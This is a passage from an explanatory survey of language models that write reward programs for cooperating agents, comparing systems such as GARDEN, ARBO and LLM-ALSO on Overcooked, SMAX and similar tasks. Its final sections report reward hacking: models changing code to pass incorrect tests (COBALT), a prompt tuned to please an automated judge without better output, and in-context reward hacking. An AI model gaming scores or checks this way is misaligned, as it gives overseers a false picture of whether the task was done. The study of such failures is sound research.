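Penalties alone stopped the invalid soups but left the chefs with no reason to start cooking, so they didn't deliver any valid ones either. Both gaps were negative, as they should be, but the return was zero.

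The other program in the first round rewarded both chefs when either placed a useful ingredient, and slightly penalized picking up a dish too early. The return rose to 110.7, although the gap for picking up an invalid soup was still slightly positive. In the second round, the designer made that gap slightly negative, which changed almost nothing. It also tried giving the supplier credit when the cook collected a valid soup, and this version performed best, with a return of 128.7.

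The evidence for that last step is weak. The improvement of about 17 points comes from a single run per program, and the winning program averaged only 87.2 on the new seeds. The jump from 0 to 110.7 is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

Shared credit seems to have mattered more than closing the loophole. The manual reward in this task contains the same bonuses as the native shaping, including the 5 points for worthless soups, but shares them between the chefs. Its return was 65.6, compared with 0.4 for the native version. Chefs trained with the manual reward still delivered 1.20 invalid soups per episode, versus 0.17 with the repaired reward.

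### The same total, a different recipient

Urgun and Gungor tested the effect of sharing on its own by changing who received the credit in the winning reward. For placing useful ingredients, that reward gives chef i

ρᵢ = αℓᵢ + β(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂), with α = 3 and β = 1.5,

where ℓᵢ is 1 if chef i has just placed an ingredient and 0 otherwise. The first part goes only to the chef that placed it, and the second part goes to both. In the control version, the acting chef gets everything, (α + 2β)ℓᵢ.

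| Version | Cook's points for placing an ingredient | Supplier's points | Total | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credit | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 68.1 |
| Acting chef only | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.4 |

The researchers fixed the rule for the control before they saw any final results, and kept every other reward term. They recalculated the rewards for 120,000 recorded steps to confirm that the team's total was the same in both versions. The return still fell by 67.7 points (95% confidence interval 52.5 to 83.6), and it fell with every seed.

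The likely reason is that the supplier had almost no reward to learn from. In the control version, the cook earns 6 points for putting an onion in the pot, while the supplier that passed it across the counter earns nothing. The supplier shares the reward for a finished soup, but the chefs almost never finish one at the start of training. Useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, so the cook also lost most of its bonuses.

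How the reward program divides credit among agents doesn't matter if the learning algorithm adds their rewards together, because both versions then give the team the same 6 points. This applies to QMIX, the algorithm in the truck experiments, and to any other method that trains on a single team reward. Researchers who use such a method can let the algorithm divide the credit, although it may have trouble doing so when rewards are rare.

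The experiment compared only two ways of dividing the 6 points. Giving the supplier 0.5 might be enough, or an equal split might work even better. The best division probably also depends on the size of the team. With two chefs, a shared bonus is a fairly clear signal, but in a team of 20 an agent would receive most of its points for what others did. All the experiments here used two agents and one language model.

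The diagnostics also relied on human knowledge of each task. Urgun and Gungor had to know that cooking and collecting incomplete soups were the mistakes to test for, and the model received this knowledge through the measurements. Some of the benefit may therefore come from that hint rather than from the numbers. Adding a sentence about incomplete soups to the other designer's prompt would show how much of the benefit the hint explains.

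A more general measure might need less of this knowledge. The earlier version of the paper defines payoff imbalance, which for two agents is

|S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|),

where S₁ and S₂ are the shaping rewards that each agent collects over an episode. It is 0 if both get the same and 1 if one gets everything. Applied to a single placement by the cook, it is 0.5 for the shared version and 1 for the control. A designer could calculate it without knowing anything about soup, but would still have to find out by training which division works.

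## Letting the model choose its own evidence and reusing a reward in new scenarios

Urgun and Gungor decided in advance which mistakes in a reward to measure. In 2026, researchers began to leave that decision to the language model too, by giving it a workspace containing the simulation's source code and records of earlier training runs. The model can open any of these files and write small programs to analyse them. In some systems it can also train agents under a draft reward before submitting it.

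### Searching the full record

Scripted searches such as the Eureka pattern discard much of what they find. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) examined a search that organizes its attempts as a tree. Over seven robot tasks, 77% of the search's 684 reward programs neither improved on the best program so far nor appeared in a later prompt.

Their own system, ARBO, keeps every attempt. The name stands for agentic reward black-box optimization. The search is "black-box" because the only way to score a reward is to train a policy under it, and "agentic" because the model works through many tool calls instead of answering a single prompt. Each round has four steps:

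1. A fixed schedule instructs the model either to refine the best reward so far or to start a new design.
2. The model reads whichever earlier records it selects. They contain the code, score, reward curves and error messages of every attempt, and the model's own notes.
3. It writes a batch of reward programs and updates its notes.
4. A separate program trains a policy under each reward and records the results, which the model can't alter.

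The schedule counters the models' tendency to make small changes to their best attempt. It begins with at least five rounds of new designs, then switches to refinement. After 20 rounds without an improvement, it calls for up to five more rounds of new designs. On a power-grid task, ARBO lost most of its gain without these exploratory rounds. An ordinary coding agent with the same model and number of attempts also failed to achieve most of the gain, so access to tools wasn't enough by itself.

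ARBO did best where the task's own score gives little guidance. On ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, its best rewards led to an average success rate of 91.8%, compared with 79.2% for Eureka and 70.7% for the average of five scripted methods. Every search used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, and could test up to 128 rewards. Each reward was scored on only one training seed, so some of the best results may be due to luck.

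Traffic control was the only test with several independent learners, one for each set of traffic lights. The learners don't communicate, so the reward has to encourage them to coordinate. Three of the four road networks have more than one controlled junction. All the methods finished at nearly the same level, and ARBO's gain was 0.95 times the average gain of the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to the delay measurements available at every step, which make it easy to tell good behaviour from bad. ARBO's advantage therefore comes from tasks with a single learner.

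### One reward for a family of scenarios

A reward that works in one kitchen layout may fail in another, and searching for a new one for every layout would take a lot of compute. *GARDEN* (Urgun, October 2026) tested whether a language model could write one reward program for a family of scenarios that share the same rules but vary in layout, team size or opponents. The model develops the reward on some of the scenarios, and the rest stay hidden until the reward is final.

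| Game | Scenarios used during design | Hidden scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Cramped Room, Bottleneck, Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit |
| SMAX | 8 units against 9; 5 marines against 6; 5 random units against 5 | 10 marines against 11; 10 random units against 10 |

Overcooked is the two-chef cooking game from the reward-repair study. SMAX is a combat game based on StarCraft, where a team has to defeat enemies that follow built-in rules. Each game gets its own reward program. At every step, the program calculates a shaping reward ρᵢ for each agent i, which trains on

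rᵢ = r_task + λρᵢ.

Here r_task is the team's reward for delivering a dish or winning the battle, and λ is a fixed weight, 0.1 in Overcooked and 0.01 in SMAX. The program can keep a small memory during an episode, such as who placed an ingredient earlier. The program replaces the game's native shaping, although the model may read the native code.

The designer is GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. It can inspect the source code, recorded behaviour, learning curves and saved policies, and it decides what to examine without a checklist. The search runs for three generations. In each generation, two separate sessions of the model submit one reward program each. A session can see all completed work from earlier generations but not the other session's work in the current one, so the two designs are less likely to repeat the same mistake.

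Each session can also run up to two learning probes, which here are complete training runs of about five million steps. A search has six sessions, so it can run at most 12 probes. Testing all six submitted programs on the three development scenarios takes another 18 runs, minus any that an identical probe has already covered.

A fixed formula then picks the winner:

S(R) = (1/|𝒟|) Σₘ [Jₘ(R) − Nₘ] / max(|Nₘ|, 1).

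𝒟 is the set of development scenarios. Jₘ(R) is the average task return in scenario m after training with reward R, and Nₘ is the return with native shaping. A rise in return from 100 to 150 scores 0.5. For win rates, which never exceed 1, the divisor is 1, so a rise from 30% to 90% scores 0.6.

Dividing the gain by the return from native shaping puts returns of different sizes on a common scale, but it also gives more weight to scenarios where native shaping does badly. In Overcooked, a rise from 20 to 60 counts as 2.0 and a rise from 200 to 240 counts as 0.2, although both amount to two extra dishes.

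After the selection, Urgun froze the program and trained new agents from scratch in the hidden scenarios. No trained behaviour carried over, so the experiment tests whether the reward transfers. This separation between design and evaluation is stricter than in *ENPIRE* (2026), where a coding agent builds rewards for real robots. In one example, the agent wrote a program to detect whether a zip tie was fastened. It couldn't train on the evaluation images or change the scoring, but it could study its failures on those images.

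### Results in the hidden scenarios

With ten training seeds per scenario, GARDEN's reward raised the Overcooked return over native shaping by 58.2% in Forced Coordination and by 52.5% in Counter Circuit. The Counter Circuit result has a standard error of 15.8 points, which implies that individual runs typically differed from the average by about 50 points, so some may have done no better than native shaping.

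For SMAX, Urgun ran two other searches with the same model, selection rule, and number of candidates and probes. In one, the model received a standard set of training statistics. In the other, it refined the best earlier reward in the style of Eureka. The model could not use a shell or write its own analyses in either search.

| Reward | 10 marines against 11 | 10 random units against 10 | Mean win rate | Model calls | Input tokens |
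|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native shaping | 27.3% ± 1.0 | 74.6% ± 1.8 | 51.0% | – | – |
| Fixed diagnostics | 91.2% ± 0.7 | 77.1% ± 0.9 | 84.2% | 18 | 3.5 million |
| Eureka-style reflection | 87.6% ± 0.9 | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 79.2% | 18 | 3.3 million |
| GARDEN | 96.1% ± 0.9 | 83.6% ± 0.9 | 89.9% | 155 | 15.0 million |

The ± figures are standard errors. Nearly 90% of GARDEN's average gain over native shaping came from the marine battle, where all three generated rewards did far better than the native one. Fixed diagnostics alone achieved about 85% of the average gain, so most of the improvement didn't require letting the model choose its own evidence.

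The battles between random units were a harder test of transfer. The Eureka-style reward finished 3.8 points below native shaping there, a gap of slightly less than two standard errors. A reward can thus triple the win rate in one hidden scenario and fail to help, or even do some harm, in another. Only GARDEN's reward produced a large gain in both scenarios.

### Two investigations

One of the development scenarios pits five marines against six. Agents trained with the model's first draft of the reward won 22 of 256 test battles (8.6%). The model then examined recordings of the fights and counted missed opportunities to fire. In the next draft, it removed the penalty each marine received for its own death, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised the terms for attacking, evading and finishing the battle. Agents trained with this draft, using the same seed and number of steps,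 won 238 of 256 (93.0%).

A likely explanation is that the individual penalty made the marines too cautious. A marine that holds back protects itself but leaves its teammates outnumbered. The win rate alone couldn't have shown whether the problem was caution, poor aim or bad positioning. But the model changed several terms at once and tested each draft with only one training run, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. Restoring the individual penalty in the revised draft would test the explanation directly.

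In Bottleneck, the model wrote a program to analyse eight recorded episodes and found that the chefs never used the second pot. It then wrote a reward that responded to demand for ingredients, accounted for walls when measuring distance, and shared some of the credit for production. The chefs began using both pots, and deliveries rose from nine to twelve per episode. Again, the experiment doesn't identify which part of the reward caused the improvement.

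Both examples are drafts from the search, not the final program. They show that the model can find a problem that a standard report might omit, but they can't show how often its investigations lead to a better reward.

### Better evidence or more inference?

GARDEN did 5.7 points better than fixed diagnostics, but it used more than eight times as many model calls and over four times as many input tokens. Urgun acknowledges that the two methods differ in the evidence provided, the use of past designs and the amount of inference. The improvement may have come from giving the model the right recordings or from using more inference.

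Experiments with single robots offer some support for giving the model better evidence. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave their system and Eureka the same model and training budget. On two tasks, adding analysis of robot videos raised the success rate from 55% to 83%. But analyzing the videos also takes extra inference, and the number of rewards tried per round made a large difference as well. The full system succeeded 20% of the time with one reward per round and every time with eight.

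*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed set of controls. A single agent has to find a key and open a door, and Claude Haiku 4.5 can revise the reward up to three times after short trials. The researchers varied what the model received with each request for a revision.

| Feedback | Success, DoorKey | Success, KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, a list of common mistakes and an automatic diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
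| Scores and the list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

The list contained warnings about problems such as rewarding every step so generously that the agent has no need to finish the task. It was the same in every round, yet it accounted for most of the gain in KeyCorridor. The further gain from the diagnosis could be due to chance.

In a later test with three models, including Claude Opus 5, Wang and colleagues included the same advice and a full description of the interface in the prompt for the first draft. The benefit of refinement then varied by task and model, and none of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Another control, which used four model calls and the same number of training episodes but no refinement, was also competitive. Much of the improvement that seems to come from diagnosis may therefore come from better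 instructions and a few more attempts.

One useful control for GARDEN would give the fixed-diagnostics designer 155 calls and 15 million tokens to study its standard reports. If it then matched GARDEN, the additional inference would explain the difference between them. Another control would run a short search with a fresh model that has the written findings from GARDEN's investigations but no access to the files. If this search matched GARDEN, the difference would be due to the evidence in those findings.

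Whether the extra inference is worthwhile also depends on how long training takes. ARBO used about 177,000 input tokens per reward, 45 times as many as Eureka. Each reward then needed a training run that averaged between 9 minutes and more than two hours, depending on the task. Reading more records may save more compute than it uses if it prevents a few wasted runs. GARDEN used far more tokens, about 2.5 million input tokens for each of its six submitted programs, but a reward that works in several scenarios spreads those tokens across them.

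### How strong is the transfer result?

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Urgun ran each search only once, as in the reward-repair study. The standard errors in the table leave out variation between searches, so they can't establish that GARDEN is the better search method. The Overcooked experiments compared GARDEN only with native shaping, not with a competing search.

The researcher had examined one of the hidden SMAX scenarios in pilot experiments before settling on the split and the training budget. The model couldn't see the results from that scenario, but the setup may have favoured it. Both games are also public benchmarks, so GPT-6.1 Sol may have read about the hidden scenarios in training, even though they were absent from the workspace. Newly invented kitchens and battles would avoid both problems.

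The native baseline may have been weak too. The reference settings for Overcooked gradually remove the shaping during training, so agents eventually learn from deliveries alone, but here both the native and the generated shaping stayed constant. Agents trained with native shaping could therefore keep collecting bonuses for intermediate steps, and some of GARDEN's lead may come from a constant schedule that suits its reward better than the native one.

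Five million steps is also fairly short. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) used 30 million steps, with a shaping period of 15 million, for new kitchens in Overcooked V2, a later version of the game. The SMAX marine battle is also difficult. According to *JaxMARL* (2023), which introduced SMAX, it is significantly harder than the original StarCraft version.

A low win rate after five million steps might therefore mean that agents learn slowly under native shaping, not that they can't learn to win. In the reward-repair study by Urgun and Gungor, the lead over the Eureka pattern shrank when training lasted twice as long. Longer runs with both constant and fading shaping would show whether GARDEN's reward improves final behaviour or mainly speeds up learning.

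Urgun wrote GARDEN and co-wrote the repair study with Gungor, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other. ARBO, by Li and colleagues in a different group, supports giving the model access to the full record, but tests each reward only on the task it was written for. No other group appears to have repeated the transfer experiment.

### Changing the reward during training

In *LLM-ALSO*, an independent group, Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), had language models change the reward while cooperating agents were learning. The agents play Level-Based Foraging, the food-collecting game from the reward-repair study. Early in training they mostly need encouragement to explore, and later they may need to learn to divide up the food.

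One language model, the critic, reads the scores and a summary of behaviour, such as failed attempts to collect food. It writes a diagnosis, and a second model, the generator, proposes new settings. Both work within a fixed formula,

F = β[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)], with Φ(s) = Σₖ wₖφₖ(s).

The six components φₖ include measures of exploration, approaching food and readiness to collect it together. The generator sets their weights wₖ, which add up to 1, and the overall strength β. The formula looks like potential-based shaping, but Wu and colleagues don't claim the usual guarantee because the components can depend on a record of past events as well as the current game state.

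At two checkpoints during training, the program copies the agents and briefly trains one copy under each of six proposed reward settings and another under the current setting. Under a fixed rule, the program adopts a proposal only if it clearly outperforms the current setting. In one run, the best proposal at the first checkpoint scored 0.383 against 0.216 for the current setting, and the program adopted it. At the second checkpoint, the best proposal scored 0.767 against 0.765, so the program kept the current setting.

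Across five maps and two learning algorithms, LLM-ALSO had the highest average return in nine of ten settings. The clearest gain with MAPPO was on the largest map, where three agents collect four items. LLM-ALSO's average return during training there was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a fixed reward from a single language model and 0.42 without shaping. Its best return was 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.75. With QMIX on the same map, the best return was only 0.10, so the algorithm barely learned even with a better reward.

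Extra attempts may also explain some of the improvement here. The 14 short trials add 4.2 million training steps in most settings, twice the length of the final run. Training continues with the winning proposal's agents as well as its reward, so the program can also keep a group that happened to learn well. Training seven copies under the same reward and keeping the best would show how much this selection contributes. Wu and colleagues tested the value of a separate critic in one setting. The average return was 0.32 with both models and 0.26 with one model doing both jobs, while the best return hardly changed.

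### "The end of reward engineering"

The January 2026 position paper *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) goes much further than any of these experiments, arguing that hand-written rewards for multi-agent systems are "becoming obsolete". Su, Sun and Yu expect people to describe goals in ordinary language, and language models to turn those descriptions into rewards and adapt them as conditions change. They also expect goals described this way to be closer to what people intend and easier to check.

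Their evidence comes mainly from work on single robots, especially Eureka, and they say that direct multi-agent demonstrations "remain limited". They propose five experiments but report no results. One would use the same written goal for 2, 5 and 10 agents. They predict almost no loss of performance and say that a failure to transfer would count against their argument.

GARDEN is the closest test so far, and it partly supports these predictions. Code found by a search with teams of five and eight also worked for teams of ten. But the Eureka-style reward didn't beat native shaping in one of two hidden scenarios, so a language model doesn't reliably produce rewards that transfer. Nobody has yet tested the prediction that design effort stays constant up to 50 agents.

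LLM-ALSO offers some evidence that changing a reward during training can help. But several of its proposed changes did worse than leaving the reward alone, which illustrates why Su and colleagues warn that frequent changes may destabilize learning. Its program rejected these proposals only after trial runs.

People still did a good deal of reward engineering in both studies. Urgun chose the development scenarios, the selection formula and the weight on the shaping reward, and Wu and colleagues wrote the six components. The agents in both studies learned from numerical rewards, whereas the position paper describes agents that would coordinate through a shared understanding of language. None of the studies measured how many hours of human work the model saved, which would be the most direct test of whether it replaces the engineer.

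Programs written by language models could also make some rewards unnecessary. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents write the team's policies directly, with a separate program for each role in Overcooked V2. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes policy code that works in new Overcooked kitchens without further calls to a language model, though less well in Forced Coordination. These methods still need a score to tell good programs from bad ones, but not a shaping reward that a neural network can learn from.

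Su and colleagues predict more modestly that, in the near future, language models will draft rewards and human engineers will refine them. In GARDEN, the model already drafts and refines the reward, while the researcher decides which scenarios and scores the reward has to satisfy.

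## High scores without the intended behaviour

A language model can write the rewards, but people still have to decide what counts as success. The researcher has to express the goal in the payoff rather than in a hand-tuned reward, and the loop optimises whatever the payoff measures.

The loop can catch a bad reward if the payoff is sound. The diagnostic program that Wang and colleagues used flags possible "reward flooding" (overly generous rewards for intermediate steps) when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20% of episodes. The worthless soups in Overcooked were detectable in a similar way because they earned no task reward. These checks need a reliable measure of success, and the program raised false alarms on simulated running robots, which have no yes-or-no measure.

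If the payoff is wrong, the loop has nothing to check it against. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such failures partly to compression. A score simplifies a complicated goal, and optimizing the score leaves a lasting gap between the result and the goal.

### The same harvest, shared differently

The payoff in Harvest is the average number of apples per agent. Suppose that under one set of taxes, each of the seven agents picks 46 apples, close to GPT-4o mini's average result. Under another set, two agents pick 126 each and the other five pick 14 each. The group collects 322 apples in both cases, so the payoff is still 46.

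The tax refunds reduce the inequality but don't change the payoff, as the table shows for a tax rate of 0.10 in every bracket.

| Outcome | Apples picked | Reward after tax and refund | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46 each | 46 each | 46 |
| Unequal | 126 for two agents, 14 for five | 94 for two agents, 27 for five | 46 |

In the prompts used by Gasztowtt and colleagues, the history would list both the equal and the unequal outcome as "about 46", so the language model would have no basis for choosing the equal one. If the unequal outcome produced one more apple per agent, the loop would favour it.

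This example is invented, and the published results don't show how equally the agents shared the real harvests. Gasztowtt and colleagues call their measure of welfare "naive" and write that a real measure should probably have several parts.

Reporting equality in the history, as Gallego did in Clean Up, wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If the model's goal is still to maximize reward, equality is only information about how to raise it. Equality becomes a goal only if the designer's payoff includes it, and someone has to decide how many apples a more equal division is worth.

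### More search can make the result worse

A small error in the payoff may do little harm when the designer tests a few proposals and a lot when it tests many. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, illustrates this with five invented behaviours. The best one has a true value of 0.9 and turns up in 16% of tries. The rarest turns up once in 200 tries and is worth only 0.1, but a flawed score gives it a perfect 1.0. A program tries several behaviours at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi's formula gives these averages:

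| Number of tries | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 80 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Up to about eight tries, the score and the true value rise together. By 80 tries, the number of training runs in one Eureka search, the true value has fallen almost back to where it started, while the score is still rising. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the longer search had worked better.

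*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same rise and fall in a broad class of methods that pick the highest-scoring of several answers. But Wahi points out that more search does no harm if the score overrates every behaviour by the same amount, because it still ranks them correctly.

A dozen proposals from a language model may exploit a flaw in the payoff as effectively as many more random ones, because the model's proposals are targeted. Language models are therefore not necessarily safer than bandits here, even though they settle after a few dozen proposals at most.

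### What human raters saw

Real benchmarks have flawed scores too. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of simulated robots trained with automatically designed rewards. They rated whether each robot had completed its task and, for most clips, whether it had done so as they expected, which they called naturalness. They didn't know which method had produced each clip.

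The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the clips rank in the same order on both measures.

| Tasks | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm moving objects) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
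| Assistax (robot arm caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid walking or crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The two lowest correlations seem to have different causes. In Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark, often because they couldn't see whether the robot's tool was touching the patient. They gave lower scores than the benchmark in HumanoidBench because it rewarded upright forward movement that they didn't consider walking.

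Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The reference reward comes with the environment, and most of the searches used it as their objective there. To test whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earn a comparable reward, so the fault is in the reference reward.

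In Assistax, one robot arm learned to scratch a simulated patient's itch and scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The same policy did poorly on another Assistax reward, based on human preferences, so a second measure could have exposed the problem.

The study is small, and both raters helped write the paper and knew the tasks well. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks, and the interval for Assistax runs from no correlation to a strong one. Still, few people would dispute some of the failures, such as hopping backwards when the task is to walk.

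These tasks also involve robots rather than populations, so they aren't evidence of how often a tax designer would go wrong. Problems in a population may be harder to spot by eye. A viewer notices an odd walk within seconds but might watch seven agents for a whole episode without realizing that two of them took most of the apples, though a program can easily count each agent's apples.

### Letting the user choose the trade-off

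Some reward designers let people state several goals and choose how to balance them. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a health programme in India. The non-profit ARMMAN sends weekly voice messages about maternal and child health, and health workers phone some of the recipients to encourage them to listen. In the simulation, the workers can call 210 of 2,100 people each week for 12 weeks.

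The reward in this problem sets how much a person's listening is worth, depending on their income, education and age. A planning rule then estimates how much value each call would add and picks the 210 most valuable. Raising the reward for low-income listeners therefore gets them more calls. Unlike the agents in Harvest, these people don't train on the reward or respond to one another.

A health worker might ask the system to prioritize both low-income people and older people, who compete for the same calls. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024) introduced an earlier method in which a language model writes several reward programs and chooses which one to use. Verma and colleagues found that the model sometimes chose a reward that helped one group a lot and harmed the other.

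Their own system, the Social Choice Language Model, takes the final choice away from the language model:

1. Gemini Pro writes 20 reward programs over five rounds.
2. A scorer simulates the calls under each program and scores the results separately for each goal in the request.
3. An adjudicator combines these scores with a welfare function that the user has picked, and selects the program with the highest result.

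The choice of welfare function can decide the winner. Suppose three programs receive these scores:

| Program | Low-income people | Older people | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the scores, so it selects program A, even though older people gain very little from it. Egalitarian welfare is the lowest score, so it selects C, the best program for whichever group does worse. Nash welfare is the product of the scores, so one low score reduces it sharply. It selects B, a compromise between a high total and an even split.

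In the orchard, the average harvest is a utilitarian measure, so it is the same for both outcomes. The egalitarian measure is 46 apples for the equal outcome and 14 for the unequal one. But an outcome where every agent picks 15 apples would also score higher than the unequal one on this measure, although the group would collect only a third as much. Nash welfare, calculated as a geometric mean so that it is measured in apples, is 46 for the equal outcome, 26 for the unequal one and 15 for the one where every agent picks 15.

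Verma and colleagues tested requests to prioritize two groups at once. With the simulation-based scorer, their system beat all the purely language-model methods on both the combined gain and the smaller of the two groups' gains, whichever welfare function it used. When a language model rated the programs from 1 to 5 instead, the system did less well but still beat the other methods.

Another test measured how far benefits shifted between groups that the request didn't mention. For example, prioritizing low-income people may, as a side effect, take calls away from highly educated people. The researchers then added an instruction to avoid such shifts.

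| Who picks the reward | Instruction to avoid side effects | Gain for prioritized groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model | Yes | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Adjudicator (utilitarian) | No | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Adjudicator (utilitarian) | Yes | 15.4% | 0.099 |

When the language model picked the reward, the added instruction eliminated the gain and barely reduced the side effects. With the adjudicator, the instruction cut the side effects by about two thirds without reducing the gain. Stating a goal in the prompt was therefore much less effective than scoring every candidate on that goal.

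The system also tolerates some error in the scores. If every estimate is between 90% and 111% of the true value, Verma and colleagues' proof guarantees that the selected program achieves at least 0.9² = 81% of the best available welfare. This guarantee covers errors in measuring the stated goals, but it doesn't cover cases where a goal was left out.

The adjudicator's "voters" are the goals in a request, whereas in *LLM Economist* simulated workers elected their tax designer. A group that the request leaves out has no vote unless the user adds a goal to protect it. All the results come from simulation. The data on how people listen without a call are real, but the effects of the calls are synthetic because the programme had recorded too few of them.

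### Who checks the evaluator?

An adjudicator's decisions can only be as good as the scores it receives. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that its automated judge, a model that can interpret images, scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. People noticed this when they looked at the clips, and the researchers rendered them again. The researchers also found inaccurate task descriptions, which could mislead both the judge and the model writing the rewards.

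The judge, Claude Opus 5, was least accurate on the policies with the highest benchmark scores. Its ratings of these policies differed from the scores by 0.42 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on the judge may therefore have trouble telling good policies from very good ones. But this comparison assumes that the benchmark is right, and a judge should disagree with some of the high scores in HumanoidBench.

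Better procedures can arguably contain the problem. GARDEN, for example, uses a fixed rule to select the reward, so the language model can't make the choice itself, and hides the test scenarios from the model, so it can't tailor a reward to them.

Urgun used the same task return to score the development and hidden scenarios. In the combat game, a team gets 1 point if it destroys every enemy and at least one of its own units survives. A marine team that wins with one survivor therefore scores the same as one that wins with all ten. If the user cared about losses, a reward that taught agents to sacrifice their teammates could still pass every development and hidden test.

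Wahi makes the same distinction between new test cases and new evaluators. New cases can expose a system that has memorized the old ones, but if the same evaluator scores them, they may miss a shortcut that exploits a flaw in that evaluator on every case. A second evaluator can expose the shortcut if it doesn't share the flaw. In Harvest, a researcher could record the lowest individual harvest, keep it out of the search, and check it at the end. If the researcher then used it to choose between tax schedules, it would become part of the payoff and no longer be an independent check.

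### In-context reward hacking

A language model can learn to exploit a flawed score without any change to its weights. Pan et al. showed this in 2024 with models that received feedback on their outputs or repeatedly revised their own work. The effect is called in-context reward hacking. A language model that designs rewards could do the same using the history in its prompt.

Later work has found the problem in newer models. *COBALT* (2026) gave models programming tasks with some incorrect test cases. The models could change their code but not the tests, so they had to keep correct programs despite false feedback. Even the latest models often changed their code to satisfy the incorrect tests. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for such behaviour in eight settings,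 five of which don't involve coding.

Wahi describes a system in commercial use where a program repeatedly revised a prompt to satisfy an automated judge. One revision raised the share of explanations that the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

None of these studies tests a language model that sets rewards for other agents. Researchers could run such a test in the tax experiments by recording each agent's harvest and checking whether the gap between the largest and smallest grows as the average rises. They could then compare the language model with random search at the same average harvest. A larger gap under the language model would suggest that it raises the payoff at some agents' expense in ways that random search doesn't.
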